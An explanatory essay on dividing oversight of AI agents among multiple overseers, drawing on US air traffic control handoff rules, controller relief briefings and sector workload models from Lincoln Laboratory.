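# Handoffs between the overseers of AI agents, with air traffic control as the test case

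## What is a handoff between overseers, and why is oversight divided at all?

A handoff between overseers is the transfer of an AI agent, or of an aircraft, from one party responsible for watching it to another. A flight across the United States passes from one air traffic controller to the next, each responsible for one block of sky, under rules about what each must tell the next. Organisations that run AI agents now have a similar problem, because agents can work in numbers that no single person could follow, and some leave their owner's computer systems to operate in somebody else's.

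A current AI agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, breaks the loop into steps. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools (running code, sending an email, placing an order), observes what happened, and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops doesn't loop. The loop makes agents harder to oversee because nobody sets out their actions in advance. Each action depends on the result of the previous one, so approving a task does not mean approving everything the agent will do to finish it.

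An overseer is a person or program charged with watching agents and able to correct or stop them. The overseer has to see what the agent does, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene if it isn't. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that intervening requires both enough understanding to recognise that something needs doing and enough control to do it. They warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means creates an illusion of human control. They also insist that oversight never arises by accident and has to be assigned to someone, which matters a good deal once an agent crosses from one organisation to another.

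Gaube and colleagues write about human overseers, but software can also do much of the watching. An overseer that is a program, often another AI model, is called a monitor. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational steps that prevent failures before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for review after the fact or at the level of policy. This distinction matters less for handoffs, because whoever takes over a running agent needs to be able to both watch and steer it.

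### Why one overseer is not enough

The simplest reason to divide oversight is the volume of work that agents produce. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, which had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had around 10,000 agents running at once. They reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. In that time they sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens of text (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one).

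That works out at about eight and a half messages a second. If each message took five seconds to read, keeping up would take 43 people reading for three and a half days without sleep. The messages were also only a small part of what the agents wrote. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading everything as the agents wrote it would have occupied roughly 74,000 people. This is a crude estimate, and no sensible overseer would try to read every line, but it gives an idea of how much has to go unread.

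OpenAI's staff did steer the run, one group of agents at a time. They moved agents over from other problems, gave them a related result that another set of agents had just found, switched them to a newer version of the model partway through, and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to carry the most useful ideas from group to group. OpenAI also kept what it calls strict safeguards in place, including monitoring and isolation, but it doesn't describe who or what did the monitoring or how they divided it. The agents' groups don't show this, because OpenAI formed them to try different versions of the problem and different approaches to it, and how to divide the monitoring is a separate decision.

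A proof is also an easier case for oversight, because software could check the finished result line by line, whatever the agents had done in the 88 hours before. If an agent pays invoices or changes a live database, a check afterwards comes too late to stop a wrong payment or a bad change.

Few organisations run anything on this scale. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare, except in coding tools that run several worker agents in parallel. If volume were the only reason to divide oversight, most companies could delay doing so.

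Limited attention isn't the only reason oversight is divided. Manheim and Homewood note that some systems act too fast for a person to step in, and that others do things whose effects people can't grasp in time, such as changing a large body of code that even its own developers only partly understand. Hiring more people to watch solves neither problem. A software monitor helps with speed, and perhaps somewhat with understanding, but it doesn't remove limits on access. Even with unlimited attention, a company's overseer, human or software, can't ordinarily look inside another company's computers or stop a process running there.

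So organisations divide the job. An overseer's jurisdiction is the set of agents, systems or actions that overseer is responsible for, and a partition is the way one or more organisations divide oversight into jurisdictions. A partition can be functional or territorial, among other possibilities. Gaube and colleagues describe a functional one, in which an operator watches single outputs, a domain expert takes the borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors how operators and developers communicate. These overseers all watch the same system at once, each looking for something different, so nothing needs handing over as it works. Airspace is partitioned by territory. Each aircraft has one responsible controller at a time, and when it moves into another jurisdiction, responsibility for it has to be handed to the next controller. AI agents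 that move between computer systems raise the same problem, whatever functional partition their owner uses internally.

### What passes from one overseer to the next

A handoff has to transfer knowledge of what the agent is doing, the channel for commanding it, and responsibility for it. Air traffic control treats these as separate and has a name for each.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, defines a handoff in *Transfer of Radar Identification* as passing an aircraft's radar identification (the knowledge of which mark on the screen is which flight) to another controller when the aircraft is about to enter that controller's airspace and radio contact will also pass. If the first controller will keep radio contact, the same handbook calls the action a "point out". SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, uses a separate term,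 "transfer of control", for passing on responsibility for keeping the aircraft clear of others. According to its *Transfer of Control* (2025), this usually happens at the boundary between the two controllers' areas.

Radio contact usually passes to the next controller a few minutes before responsibility does. During those minutes, the first controller is still responsible for the flight, but only the second can instruct it, which SKYbrary's *Transfer of Communication* calls potentially dangerous. Controllers accept this because it would be worse for an aircraft to enter a new sector before anyone there could talk to it, and because the second controller, until responsibility transfers, may not change the aircraft's path without the first controller's agreement.

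With AI agents, the three can become separated without anyone planning it. In a constructed example, a furniture maker has an agent that buys parts. An employee in the purchasing department oversees it inside the company's own systems. She can read its log, knows what the factory needs, can change its instructions, and answers for what it buys. The agent signs in to a supplier's ordering platform to buy 4,000 hinges. The platform sells hinges in boxes of ten, but the agent enters 4,000 in the quantity field.

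The supplier's monitor screens incoming orders. It lets through an order for 4,000 boxes because the account is in good standing and the monitor has no record of what the factory needs. The purchasing employee knows what the factory needs, but she sees only the agent's own report that it has ordered 4,000. Each side therefore has half of the knowledge that would expose the mistake. The command channel has split too. She can rewrite the agent's instructions or shut it down, but she can't cancel the order on the platform. The supplier can freeze the account but can't instruct the agent. Responsibility never moved, because no handoff took place when the agent entered the supplier's jurisdiction. The employee assumed the platform would flag a strange order, while the supplier assumed customers watch their own agents.

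Software developers often use "handoff" to mean one AI agent passing work to another. That is a task handoff, and it may leave the overseer unchanged. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a routing agent sends a query to a specialist agent, with all of the original context. Both agents belong to the same company, and the same person may well be watching them. If the furniture maker's agent had instead passed its order to the supplier's sales agent, the task would have moved to a new agent and a new overseer at the same time.

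### Who can set the rules

How hard it is to arrange a proper handoff depends largely on whether the two overseers answer to anyone in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can set rules for all of them. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent works only with the company's own stock-keeping agent, the head of operations can decide by memo who watches which. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under a framework that they negotiate or a mediating party sets. Each governs its own agents, but none can govern the whole environment alone. The supplier's platform is an example if its terms bind both sides, and any rule about handoffs would have to go into those terms. Open environments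 have no central authority, and any common rules come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. The purchasing agent would be in such an environment if it searched the open web for a cheaper hinge and started dealing with an unknown seller's agent. Reid and colleagues make distrust the default there, with every interaction contained and verified. The seller's side may have no overseer to hand the agent to.

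The risks accumulate from tier to tier, and an organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy, not on how capable its technology is. The tiers are less distinct in practice. A platform whose terms of service don't mention agents is nominally federated but almost open for the purposes of a handoff. The scheme is still useful because it starts with the question of who would have the authority to make two overseers cooperate.

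### Why air traffic control is the comparison

The FAA's *General Control* states that the primary purpose of air traffic control is to prevent collisions. Controllers do this mainly by separation, keeping aircraft at least a prescribed distance apart. The FAA staffs 313 air traffic control facilities, according to the National Academies' *Overall Air Traffic Control and Facility Staffing for Fiscal Year 2010–2024* (2025). Towers handle aircraft on the runways and taxiways and just before landing or after take-off. Approach control facilities guide aircraft as they climb away from airports and descend towards them. En route centres handle the long middle part of a flight, and 21 of them cover the continental United States, Alaska and some of the neighbouring ocean.

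A centre's airspace is far too big for one person, so the FAA divides it into sectors, each worked by one controller or a small team. The FAA's *Air Route Traffic Control Centers* describes the sector as the basic unit of a centre, normally staffed by a radar controller and an associate. The controllers' handbook uses the term "area of jurisdiction" for the airspace a controller is responsible for.

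The scale of air traffic control is fairly close to that of a large fleet of AI agents. The FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers* gives an average of 44,360 flights a day and 5,500 aircraft in the sky at peak times. OpenAI's mathematics run had nearly twice as many agents going at once as the United States has aircraft in the air at that peak. The FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026, with another 4,000 in training, according to its *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028*. Controllers work in shifts and spend only about four hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic, but there are still two certified controllers for every aircraft at the peak, a ratio nobody is going to match for AI agents.

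Air traffic control is worth studying because it has had to make its partition explicit. Its rules specify who is responsible for an aircraft at each moment and what must happen before that changes, and when the rules fail, investigators publish what went wrong. The chance of a fatal commercial accident in the United States has fallen 40-fold in six decades, but the National Academies credit aircraft design, collision-avoidance equipment and pilot training along with air traffic control, so the safety record alone can't show how much the handoff rules contribute. The comparison also fits some tiers better than others. Two sectors in one centre are under singular governance, and two countries' control units, which settle their transfers in letters of agreement, come close to the federated kind. Controlled airspace has no counterpart to the open web, and aircraft differ from software in other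 ways, including that they can't be copied.

Any division of oversight leaves gaps at its boundaries, as the hinge order did, because each overseer can reasonably suppose that the other is watching the agent. Under the FAA's handbook, a controller who notices an aircraft in danger must not assume that the colleague responsible for it has noticed too. Overseers can also contradict each other. If two of them can command the same agent, or if each commands one of two agents whose actions would interfere, their instructions may be sensible separately but harmful together. Workload also remains however oversight is divided. Smaller jurisdictions give each overseer fewer agents but create more boundaries, more crossings and more time spent handing over, until a further split makes more work than it saves. Larger jurisdictions reduce crossings but bring each overseer closer to the point where some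 agents go unwatched.

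## How does air traffic control hand an aircraft from one controller to the next?

In the United States, a controller may not let an aircraft enter another controller's airspace until that controller has agreed, either at the time or under a standing arrangement. Most of the handoff procedure in the FAA's controllers' handbook, *JO 7110.65BB* (2025), follows from this rule.

Suppose an airliner is cruising east at 35,000 feet and eight nautical miles a minute. In ten minutes it will cross from one sector, West, into another, East, in the same centre. At that height controllers normally keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The airliner covers five nautical miles in under 40 seconds, so even brief confusion about which controller is responsible for it matters.

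### From the offer to the boundary

The West controller begins by offering the aircraft to the East controller, by pointing at the mark on the colleague's screen, calling on a landline, or using the computer system. The FAA fixes the order of information in a spoken offer. The West controller first gives the aircraft's position relative to something both controllers can see on their displays, then its call sign, then its assigned altitude and whether it is climbing or descending, and finally anything else the East controller needs to know, such as an assigned heading, a speed restriction or a deviation from the cleared route. Putting position first makes sense because the East controller can do little with the other information before finding the right mark.

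The FAA prefers automation where workload and equipment allow it. In an automated handoff, most of these details are in the data block, the label beside the aircraft's mark on the screen. The label's fourth line holds short codes: H and three digits for an assigned heading, S and three digits for a speed. Once the East controller accepts the handoff, everything in that line counts as received, so the East controller must ask about anything unclear. The West controller must delete private notes from the line before starting the handoff and separately pass on anything important that the label doesn't show.

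The East controller must first check that this is the right aircraft, by confirming that the mark is at the position given in the offer or that the label belongs to the mark. When two facilities are involved, their computers also compare positions. If the positions differ by more than a set distance, "AMB", for ambiguity, appears in the label, and the receiving controller must tell the other facility before taking control.

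Call signs cause trouble too, because most of the FAA's flight-processing systems can't handle one that begins with a digit. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) added a rule to the handbook in July under which controllers put a Q in front, so the foreign aircraft 9HRA appears on screen as Q9HRA. Its pilot still answers to 9HRA, and a controller who passes the flight to another facility has to say the real call sign aloud.

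Once sure of the aircraft's identity, the East controller accepts the handoff on the computer or replies "radar contact". The phrase confirms that the controller has identified the aircraft and permits it to enter East's airspace. The East controller must follow any restrictions the West controller has set, and warn West if planning to delay a climb or descent that would take the aircraft out of West's airspace through its top or bottom.

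The West controller has more duties than the East controller, including completing the handoff before the aircraft reaches the boundary. Before transferring radio contact, the West controller must also resolve any potential conflict with other aircraft in West, coordinate with anyone else whose airspace the flight will cross on the way, pass on the restrictions that keep the flight separated from other aircraft, and comply with those the East controller has imposed. The West controller then tells the pilot something like "Contact Los Angeles Center, one two three point four," and the pilot changes frequency.

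Once the West controller offers the handoff, they need the East controller's spoken approval to change the aircraft's path, altitude or speed. The East controller also needs the West controller's agreement to make changes until control passes. These rules ensure that the aircraft arrives on the plan the East controller accepted, unless both agree to change it.

Control passes at an agreed place, time or altitude, usually at the boundary between the two controllers' airspace. When one sector lies above another, nobody can mark the exact point on a map beforehand because, according to SKYbrary, it may depend on how fast the aircraft climbs or descends.

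### Refusals and silence

The East controller doesn't have to take the aircraft as offered. If other traffic is crossing at 35,000 feet, for example, and the airliner would be safer at 33,000, the East controller can accept it with a restriction. In the wording given in an older edition of the FAA's handbook, the restriction goes between the call sign and "radar contact." The East controller must state any restriction needed for a safe entry before accepting the aircraft.

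The East controller can also refuse by saying "unable" and giving a reason if there is time. "Stand by" means that the controller has heard the request and will answer later. The FAA states that it is neither approval nor refusal, presumably because a busy colleague could easily hear it as a yes.

Controllers can never treat silence as consent. For one kind of automated request, the point-out, the FAA tells controllers to go back to voice if the other controller takes no action. An ordinary handoff must be finished before the aircraft reaches the boundary, so if the East controller doesn't answer, the West controller has to reach them by phone or keep the airliner out of East by turning it or putting it into a holding pattern.

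The handbook allows for sectors that are too full to take more traffic. A controller who can't estimate how long an aircraft will have to hold says "delay indefinite", and the FAA lists a saturated sector among the possible reasons. If the East controller refuses an aircraft to avoid overload, it stays with the West controller, who then has to manage a holding pattern on top of the normal traffic and may soon have to refuse aircraft too.

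### Who knows, who commands and who is responsible

If all goes well, the airliner's crossing might run as follows. The times are illustrative, and "West" and "East" stand for the two controllers.

| Time | What happens | Who has identified the flight | Who can instruct the pilot | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The airliner cruises in West | West | West | West |
| 14:04 | West offers the handoff | West, while East checks | West, but changes need East's approval | West |
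| 14:05 | East accepts | Both | West, but changes need East's approval | West |
| 14:07:00 | West tells the pilot to change frequency | Both | Nobody, for some seconds | West |
| 14:07:30 | The pilot calls East | Both | East, but changes need West's agreement | West |
| 14:10 | The airliner crosses the boundary | Both | East | East |
| 14:12 | The airliner is clear of West's traffic | East | East | East |

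By design, both controllers know about the aircraft for seven minutes. Under the FAA's *Radar*, an en route controller keeps an aircraft's label on the screen until the aircraft has left the sector and every potential conflict is resolved. Neither controller can give the pilot instructions for a short time while the pilot changes frequency. Exactly one controller is responsible for the aircraft throughout the handoff. SKYbrary calls it an important principle that only one unit controls a controlled flight at any given time, and the handoff procedure applies the same idea to individual controllers.

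From 14:07:30 to 14:10, the West controller is still responsible for the airliner but can no longer talk to the pilot directly, because the radio has passed to East. The rules limit this problem by having the West controller deal with conflicts before transferring the radio, so there should be nothing left to tell the pilot. If something new comes up, the West controller has to go through the East controller, and the airliner covers eight miles for every minute that takes.

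Controllers can shorten this period or avoid it. A local directive or agreement may let the receiving controller take control as soon as the handoff and frequency change are complete, provided it specifies how much control passes. For example, the receiver might be allowed to turn an aircraft but not to make it descend. If two aircraft could conflict near the boundary, SKYbrary advises the controllers to agree on one solution and on which frequency the aircraft will use until they are clear of each other. The West controller may then keep talking to the airliner after it enters East.

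Suppose the airliner crosses the corner of a third sector, South, for two minutes on its way to East. A full handoff to South would make the pilot change frequency twice in quick succession for little benefit, so the West controller makes a point-out instead. The South controller identifies the aircraft and replies "point out approved", and the pilot stays on West's frequency throughout. The West controller must get the South controller's approval for any later change, obey any restrictions the South controller sets, and still hand the airliner on to East.

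In a point-out, the FAA makes the South controller responsible for separating the visiting airliner from South's own traffic, while the West controller is responsible for separating it from West's. The rule of one responsible controller still works if it is applied to each pair of aircraft. For any two aircraft that might collide, it is clear who has to keep them apart, which is what matters for preventing collisions.

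### Settling routine crossings in advance

Facilities agree on how to handle routine crossings in advance, through letters of agreement, so that controllers don't spend time they need for traffic discussing each one. Under the FAA's *Letters of Agreement (LOA)*, each letter covers one subject, such as handoffs between two centres, and sets out what each side must do. A letter that delegates control describes the area and altitudes covered, the points where one facility transfers control to the other, and how the facilities will communicate. Managers must review their letters at least once a year. Within one facility, a written directive can serve the same purpose.

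These arrangements can be intricate, as in the FAA's sample procedure for flights from El Paso to Roswell whose pilots want to cruise at 28,000 feet or higher. The flights start in sector 20, climb through sector 63 and end up in sector 23. The sector 20 controller clears the aircraft to 27,000 feet and transfers its radar identification to sector 63. The sector 63 controller accepts, enters a new altitude in the aircraft's label and offers the aircraft to sector 23. The sector 20 controller, who is still talking to the pilot, sees the new altitude and the offer on the screen and clears the pilot to climb. When the sector 23 controller accepts, the sector 20 controller sends the pilot to sector 23's frequency.

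The controller of sector 63 has chosen the altitude without speaking to the pilot, and none of the three has made a phone call. If any of them deviates from the procedure, it no longer applies to that flight, and they must coordinate by voice.

Some agreements do not even require the receiving unit to accept each aircraft individually. SKYbrary's *ATC Unit Coordination* describes a "silent" transfer of control, in which aircraft that meet set conditions cross the boundary without a call. In its example, two successive aircraft pass the same planned point at the same level, at least ten nautical miles apart, and diverge after the boundary. The receiving unit still needs an estimate of when each will arrive. The transferring unit can give this by phone or send it automatically over OLDI (Online Data Interchange), which links control centres' computers in Europe.

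A similar system, AIDC (air traffic services interfacility data communications), appears in an older edition of the FAA's handbook, which says that letters of agreement should support its use. A computer message can deliver an estimate or an acceptance in a standard form, but the two facilities must agree beforehand what it commits each of them to. Where controllers can't use radar separation, the same edition tells them to transfer radio contact five minutes before the aircraft is due at the boundary, unless the units agree otherwise.

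*Conduct of Radar Handovers*, a British military regulation, sets five conditions for a radar handover: satisfactory two-way communication, a direct transfer from controller to controller, overlapping radar coverage, compliance with any standing agreement, and the resolution of conflicts beforehand. The receiving controller also reads the details back so that mistakes can be caught. If there is no landline, the transferring controller gives the pilot a position and an instruction to call the next unit unaided. When a flight is leaving for the Continent and the units have no direct link, the controller also warns the pilot that the service will stop until the pilot makes radio contact again. The pilot therefore knows that no controller is responsible during that time, which is an exception to the usual principle.

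### When the controller changes and the aircraft do not

Controllers also hand over a whole sector, with every aircraft in it, when they go on break or finish a shift. The pilots notice little beyond a new voice on the same frequency. The FAA calls this handover a position relief briefing and divides it into four steps.

First the incoming controller previews the position by reading the status displays, watching the traffic and listening to the radio, and says when the spoken briefing can begin. The outgoing controller then goes through anything abnormal, the weather, the traffic and which aircraft are in radio contact, and answers questions. Next the incoming controller states that they have taken over, which transfers responsibility for the traffic, and the outgoing controller notes the time. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to check for anything they both missed. The two controllers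 are equally responsible for a complete briefing, but only one is responsible for the traffic at any moment.

The FAA warns against relying on memory, and since July 2026 it has explicitly required both controllers to refer to their facility's checklist during the briefing. After several cases in which controllers lost contact with aircraft, the FAA's *Duty Familiarization and the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2011) added each aircraft's communication status to the checklist. The briefing also covers aircraft that the controller has already handed off but that are still in the sector, according to *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008). The airliner is in that position at 14:08, so a controller who took over West then would be responsible for a flight that they had never spoken to and that was no longer on their frequency.

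A checklist can't guarantee that the incoming controller understands the traffic. Bailey and colleagues use a model from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, in which the incoming controller should work out the outgoing controller's plan before forming a new one. A controller who knows the sector well may skip this step, rely on intuition and miss, for example, that one aircraft needs a turn in the next ten minutes. EUROCONTROL's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004) advises the outgoing controller to stay available for a few minutes after the handover, particularly when traffic is changing quickly. In the American en route facilities that Bailey and colleagues describe, the outgoing controller usually watched for less than 30 seconds.

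The FAA at the time defined an operational error as a loss of required separation caused by something a controller did or failed to do. Bailey and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which about half of all such errors occurred in the first half-hour after a change of controller, with 15 to 18 per cent in each ten-minute interval. Their own data on en route errors from 2001 to 2004 showed a similar pattern, which had lasted for two decades despite repeated attempts to improve the briefing.

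But every stint at a position includes its first ten minutes, and far fewer stints last more than 110 minutes. A later FAA study, reported in Darby's *Four Degrees of Separation* (2012), allowed for this by dividing the errors in each interval by the number of controllers working during it. It used about 1.4 million records of time on position and 290 errors from six en route centres in 2006. The error rate was lowest between 80 and 100 minutes, at 0.002 per cent, and highest between 110 and 120 minutes, at 0.006 per cent. The study concluded that there may be a vulnerable period early on, but the risk is greatest late in a long stint.

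Darby gives the average as four errors for every 100,000 times a controller signs on. That can't be right if each record is one stint, since 290 errors in 1.4 million stints is about 21 per 100,000. Four errors per 100,000 ten-minute intervals of work fits much better. The late peak probably rests on few errors, because only 290 were spread across all the intervals.

Much of the early cluster of errors seems to occur because many controllers are in their first half-hour at any given time. A bad briefing can still cause an error, and these figures don't rule out some extra risk just after a takeover. But they suggest that having fewer reliefs would be a poor way to reduce errors, since each controller would then spend longer at the screen.

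## What sets the size of a sector, and when should two be merged?

Controllers' workload usually limits how many aircraft an en route sector can take, because controllers run out of time long before the airspace is full. *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, a 2007 paper by Welch, Andrews and colleagues from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gives figures for this gap. If aircraft only had to stay seven nautical miles apart horizontally and 0.2 nautical miles apart vertically, each would need about 30 cubic nautical miles of airspace. At the busiest moment observed in the upper airspace of the north-eastern United States, there were 749 aircraft, or one in about 2,700 cubic nautical miles, which is some 90 times the room that spacing alone required.

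The FAA can therefore fit more traffic into a region by assigning more controllers to it. It usually does this by splitting a sector in two and giving each half its own team. But the new boundary creates new handoffs, so whether the split is worthwhile depends on how much of the controllers' time handoffs take compared with their other work.

### The 36-second rule

Workload intensity is the fraction of a controller's time that tasks take up. For each kind of task, it is how often the task comes up multiplied by how long it takes, so a 15-second task that comes up once a minute uses a quarter of the controller's time.

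From 1995 until late 2018, the FAA used a simple version of this idea to decide when a sector was getting too busy. Each sector had an alert value, the number of aircraft at which a computer warned staff that the sector might stop working efficiently. Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, reconstruct the rule as follows, with the crossing time in seconds:

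alert value = average time an aircraft takes to cross the sector ÷ 36

The result could not exceed 18 aircraft, and local managers could adjust it by three in either direction.

If aircraft take six minutes to cross a sector, a new one has to enter every 36 seconds on average to keep ten in it. If each arrival takes the controller 36 seconds of work, the controller is busy all the time, so ten is the limit. The table in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) gives ten aircraft for a sector that takes six minutes to cross, five for three minutes, and 18 for 11 minutes or more.

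Under this rule, each aircraft takes up 36 seconds of the controller's time, whether it stays for three minutes or ten and whether the sector is crowded or nearly empty. Only work done once per crossing would stay constant in this way, so Welch and colleagues conclude that the rule counts only handoff work. It omits the checking that continues for as long as an aircraft is in the sector and the work of keeping aircraft apart. The first omission matters most in large sectors and the second in small, crowded ones, so the rule tends to set the limit too high in both. The cap of 18 was a rough correction for large sectors.

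Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, of the FAA and one of its contractors, found further problems with the rule in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*. A sector where two streams of traffic merge needs more attention per aircraft than one where all aircraft fly in the same direction at a steady height, but the rule used 36 seconds per aircraft for both. The crossing time also varied. In one Miami sector it averaged 9.9 minutes over the working day, but the average for a single hour could differ from that by 4.1 minutes, a difference of about seven aircraft under the rule.

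When forecast traffic exceeded the alert value, supervisors could accept the extra load for a short time, split the sector or add a controller. If none of those was enough, they could ask for traffic to be delayed or rerouted. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced the formula with values from a workload-based model, partly because the old method didn't account for the complexity of each sector's traffic. Under the current order, the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, facilities can also adjust the values for storms, turbulence or broken equipment. The order doesn't give the new model's formula, but Lincoln Laboratory published the full formula for its own model, which shows how the different kinds of work add up.

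### Four kinds of work

Welch and colleagues sort everything a sector team does into four kinds of task. Background tasks, such as setting up displays and talking to supervisors, take the same time however many aircraft there are. Handoff tasks occur once per crossing and include accepting the aircraft, making the first radio call and reading its flight plan. Recurring tasks, such as scanning the traffic and checking that each flight is on its route, repeat while an aircraft is in the sector. Conflict tasks arise when two aircraft are due to pass too close, and include spotting the problem, turning one of the aircraft and putting it back on its route.

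The paper's main example is a sector with a typical volume of 10,000 cubic nautical miles and a height of 10,000 feet. Aircraft cross it in 20 minutes at 550 knots, so it is about 183 nautical miles long and 33 wide. In the table, N is the number of aircraft in the sector, T is the crossing time (1,200 seconds) and P is the interval between recurring tasks for each aircraft (300 seconds).

| Kind of work | Formula | Share of the team's time with 16 aircraft |
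|---|---|---|
| Background | fixed | 10% |
| Handoff | 15 seconds × N/T | 15 × 16/1,200 = 20% |
| Recurring | 2 seconds × N/P | 2 × 16/300 = 11% |
| Conflict | 50 seconds × conflicts per second | 50/131 = 38% |
| Total | | 79% |

The conflict term needs more explanation. Any two aircraft can come into conflict, so the number of possible conflicts depends on the number of pairs. Eight aircraft make 28 pairs and 16 make 120, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the conflicts. A larger sector spreads the same aircraft more thinly, so the rate also falls in proportion to the volume, Q. The formula is:

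conflicts per second = B × (N² + N)/Q

B is twice the required horizontal separation (7 nautical miles) times the required vertical separation (1,000 feet, or 0.165 nautical miles) times the average closing speed (440 knots, or 0.122 nautical miles a second), which comes to 0.28. The formula includes the extra N because traffic fluctuates around its average, and busy moments add more conflicts than quiet moments take away. With 16 aircraft, the formula gives one conflict every 131 seconds. The team spends 50 seconds on each, or 38 per cent of its time.

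Welch and colleagues set capacity at the point where the total reaches 80 per cent. This threshold comes from earlier simulations by David Schmidt, in which controllers reported that their sector was full at about that level. Controllers need slack because tasks arrive unevenly, and a team that is busy 100 per cent of the time on average will often have two urgent tasks at once. Other researchers put the threshold nearer 70 per cent, which would lower this sector's capacity from about 16 aircraft to between 14 and 15.

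### Where to cut

The figures below are a new calculation using the formula and parameters from Welch and colleagues, who don't split this sector themselves. The sector can be halved in two obvious ways. A cut across the flow of traffic makes two shorter sectors, and every aircraft spends ten minutes in each. A cut along the flow makes two long, narrow sectors side by side, and each aircraft stays in one of them for the full 20 minutes.

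In either case each half has a volume of 5,000 cubic nautical miles. Capacity is the value of N at which the four terms add up to 0.8. The conflict term is 50 × 0.2816 × (N² + N)/Q, or 14.08 × (N² + N)/Q. The equations for one sector in each arrangement are:

- Whole sector: 0.1 + 15N/1,200 + 2N/300 + 14.08(N² + N)/10,000 = 0.8
- One half, cut across the flow: 0.1 + 15N/600 + 2N/300 + 14.08(N² + N)/5,000 = 0.8
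- One quarter, cut across the flow: 0.1 + 15N/300 + 2N/300 + 14.08(N² + N)/2,500 = 0.8
- One half, cut along the flow: 0.1 + 15N/1,200 + 2N/300 + 14.08(N² + N)/5,000 = 0.8

Solving them gives these capacities:

| Arrangement | Teams | Aircraft per team | Aircraft in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sector | 1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Two halves, cut across the flow | 2 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Four quarters, cut across the flow | 4 | 6.9 | 27.7 |
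| Two halves, cut along the flow | 2 | 12.3 | 24.7 |

Splitting a sector between two teams raises its capacity by only a third if the cut goes across the flow of traffic, and by only about half if the cut goes along the flow. With four teams in a row, each team handles fewer than half as many aircraft as the original team did.

An example with traffic held at 16 aircraft shows why. Before the cut, handoffs take 20 per cent of the one team's time. After a cut across the flow, each team has only eight aircraft at a time, but they stay half as long, so new ones arrive as often as before and handoffs still take 20 per cent of each team's time. The same would be true with four teams or ten, because every team has to receive every aircraft. After a cut along the flow, each team receives half of the aircraft, so handoffs take only 10 per cent of its time.

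The old FAA formula is the extreme case, in which handoffs are the only work. Cutting a sector across the flow would then gain nothing. A six-minute sector has an alert value of ten, and two three-minute sectors have five each, which is the same total.

A boundary should therefore go where few aircraft cross it. Welch and colleagues note that the designers of American airspace often stretch sectors in the main direction of traffic to reduce handoff work. The paper compares two real sectors of just over 10,000 cubic nautical miles each. One is about 170 nautical miles long and has a calculated capacity of 16.3 aircraft. The other is about 80 nautical miles long and closer to square, and has a calculated capacity of 12.9.

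A sector can be too narrow to be useful. Cutting the example sector along the flow leaves two strips, each less than 17 nautical miles wide, and many aircraft would fly close to the shared boundary. Two aircraft on opposite sides of it can still collide, so their controllers would have to agree on what to do. The formula doesn't account for this coordination. It also assumes that all traffic flows lengthwise, so a storm that pushed flights sideways, or a second stream crossing the first, would remove much of the advantage of cutting along the flow. A good boundary has few aircraft crossing it and few conflicts near it.

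The seconds in the formula come from air traffic control, so we can't use them to estimate how many AI agents a person can watch. But repeated crossings add work whatever the exact number of seconds. If an agent passes through four jurisdictions during one task, four overseers have to learn what it is doing. If the same four overseers each took a quarter of the agents from start to finish, each agent would need only one overseer. Air traffic researchers have considered a similar arrangement, in which controllers follow flights instead of managing sectors.

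### How far to trust the numbers

The Lincoln Laboratory group inferred most of the task times by adjusting them until the calculated capacities were just above the highest traffic counts in real sectors. It didn't time controllers at work. The results changed as the data and the method improved.

*Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity* (Welch, Andrews and colleagues, 2008) corrected several of the values. The earlier search had produced the wrong solution for the time spent on recurring tasks, and a better solution put that time at zero. The paper also cut the average closing speed from 440 knots to 200, since aircraft on organised routes mostly fly in similar directions. With measured crossing times and an allowance for climbing and descending aircraft, the best fit was 28 seconds for a handoff and 62 for a conflict.

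With these values and all aircraft in level flight, the same split gives 18.4 aircraft for the whole sector, a total of 21.9 for two halves cut across the flow, and 29.8 for two cut along it. Four quarters cut across the flow handle 24.8 in total, so two teams working side by side would handle more aircraft than four in a row. The advantage of cutting along the flow is larger here because handoffs now take more of the time.

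Faster handoffs also become more valuable. Welch and colleagues calculated that halving handoff work would raise the total capacity of the north-eastern sectors by 32 per cent, and halving conflict work by 17 per cent. Doing both would raise it by 67 per cent, more than the sum of the separate gains, because each saving leaves more time in which to use the other.

The 2013 paper used a much larger data set, covering the ten busiest days of 2007 at each of the 20 en route centres in the continental United States. It contained 9,170 sector-days, each one sector's record for one day. The best fit gave 14 seconds for a handoff and nine for a recurring task, with an average capacity of 17.8 aircraft. The highest count was at or below the calculated capacity in about 95 per cent of cases.

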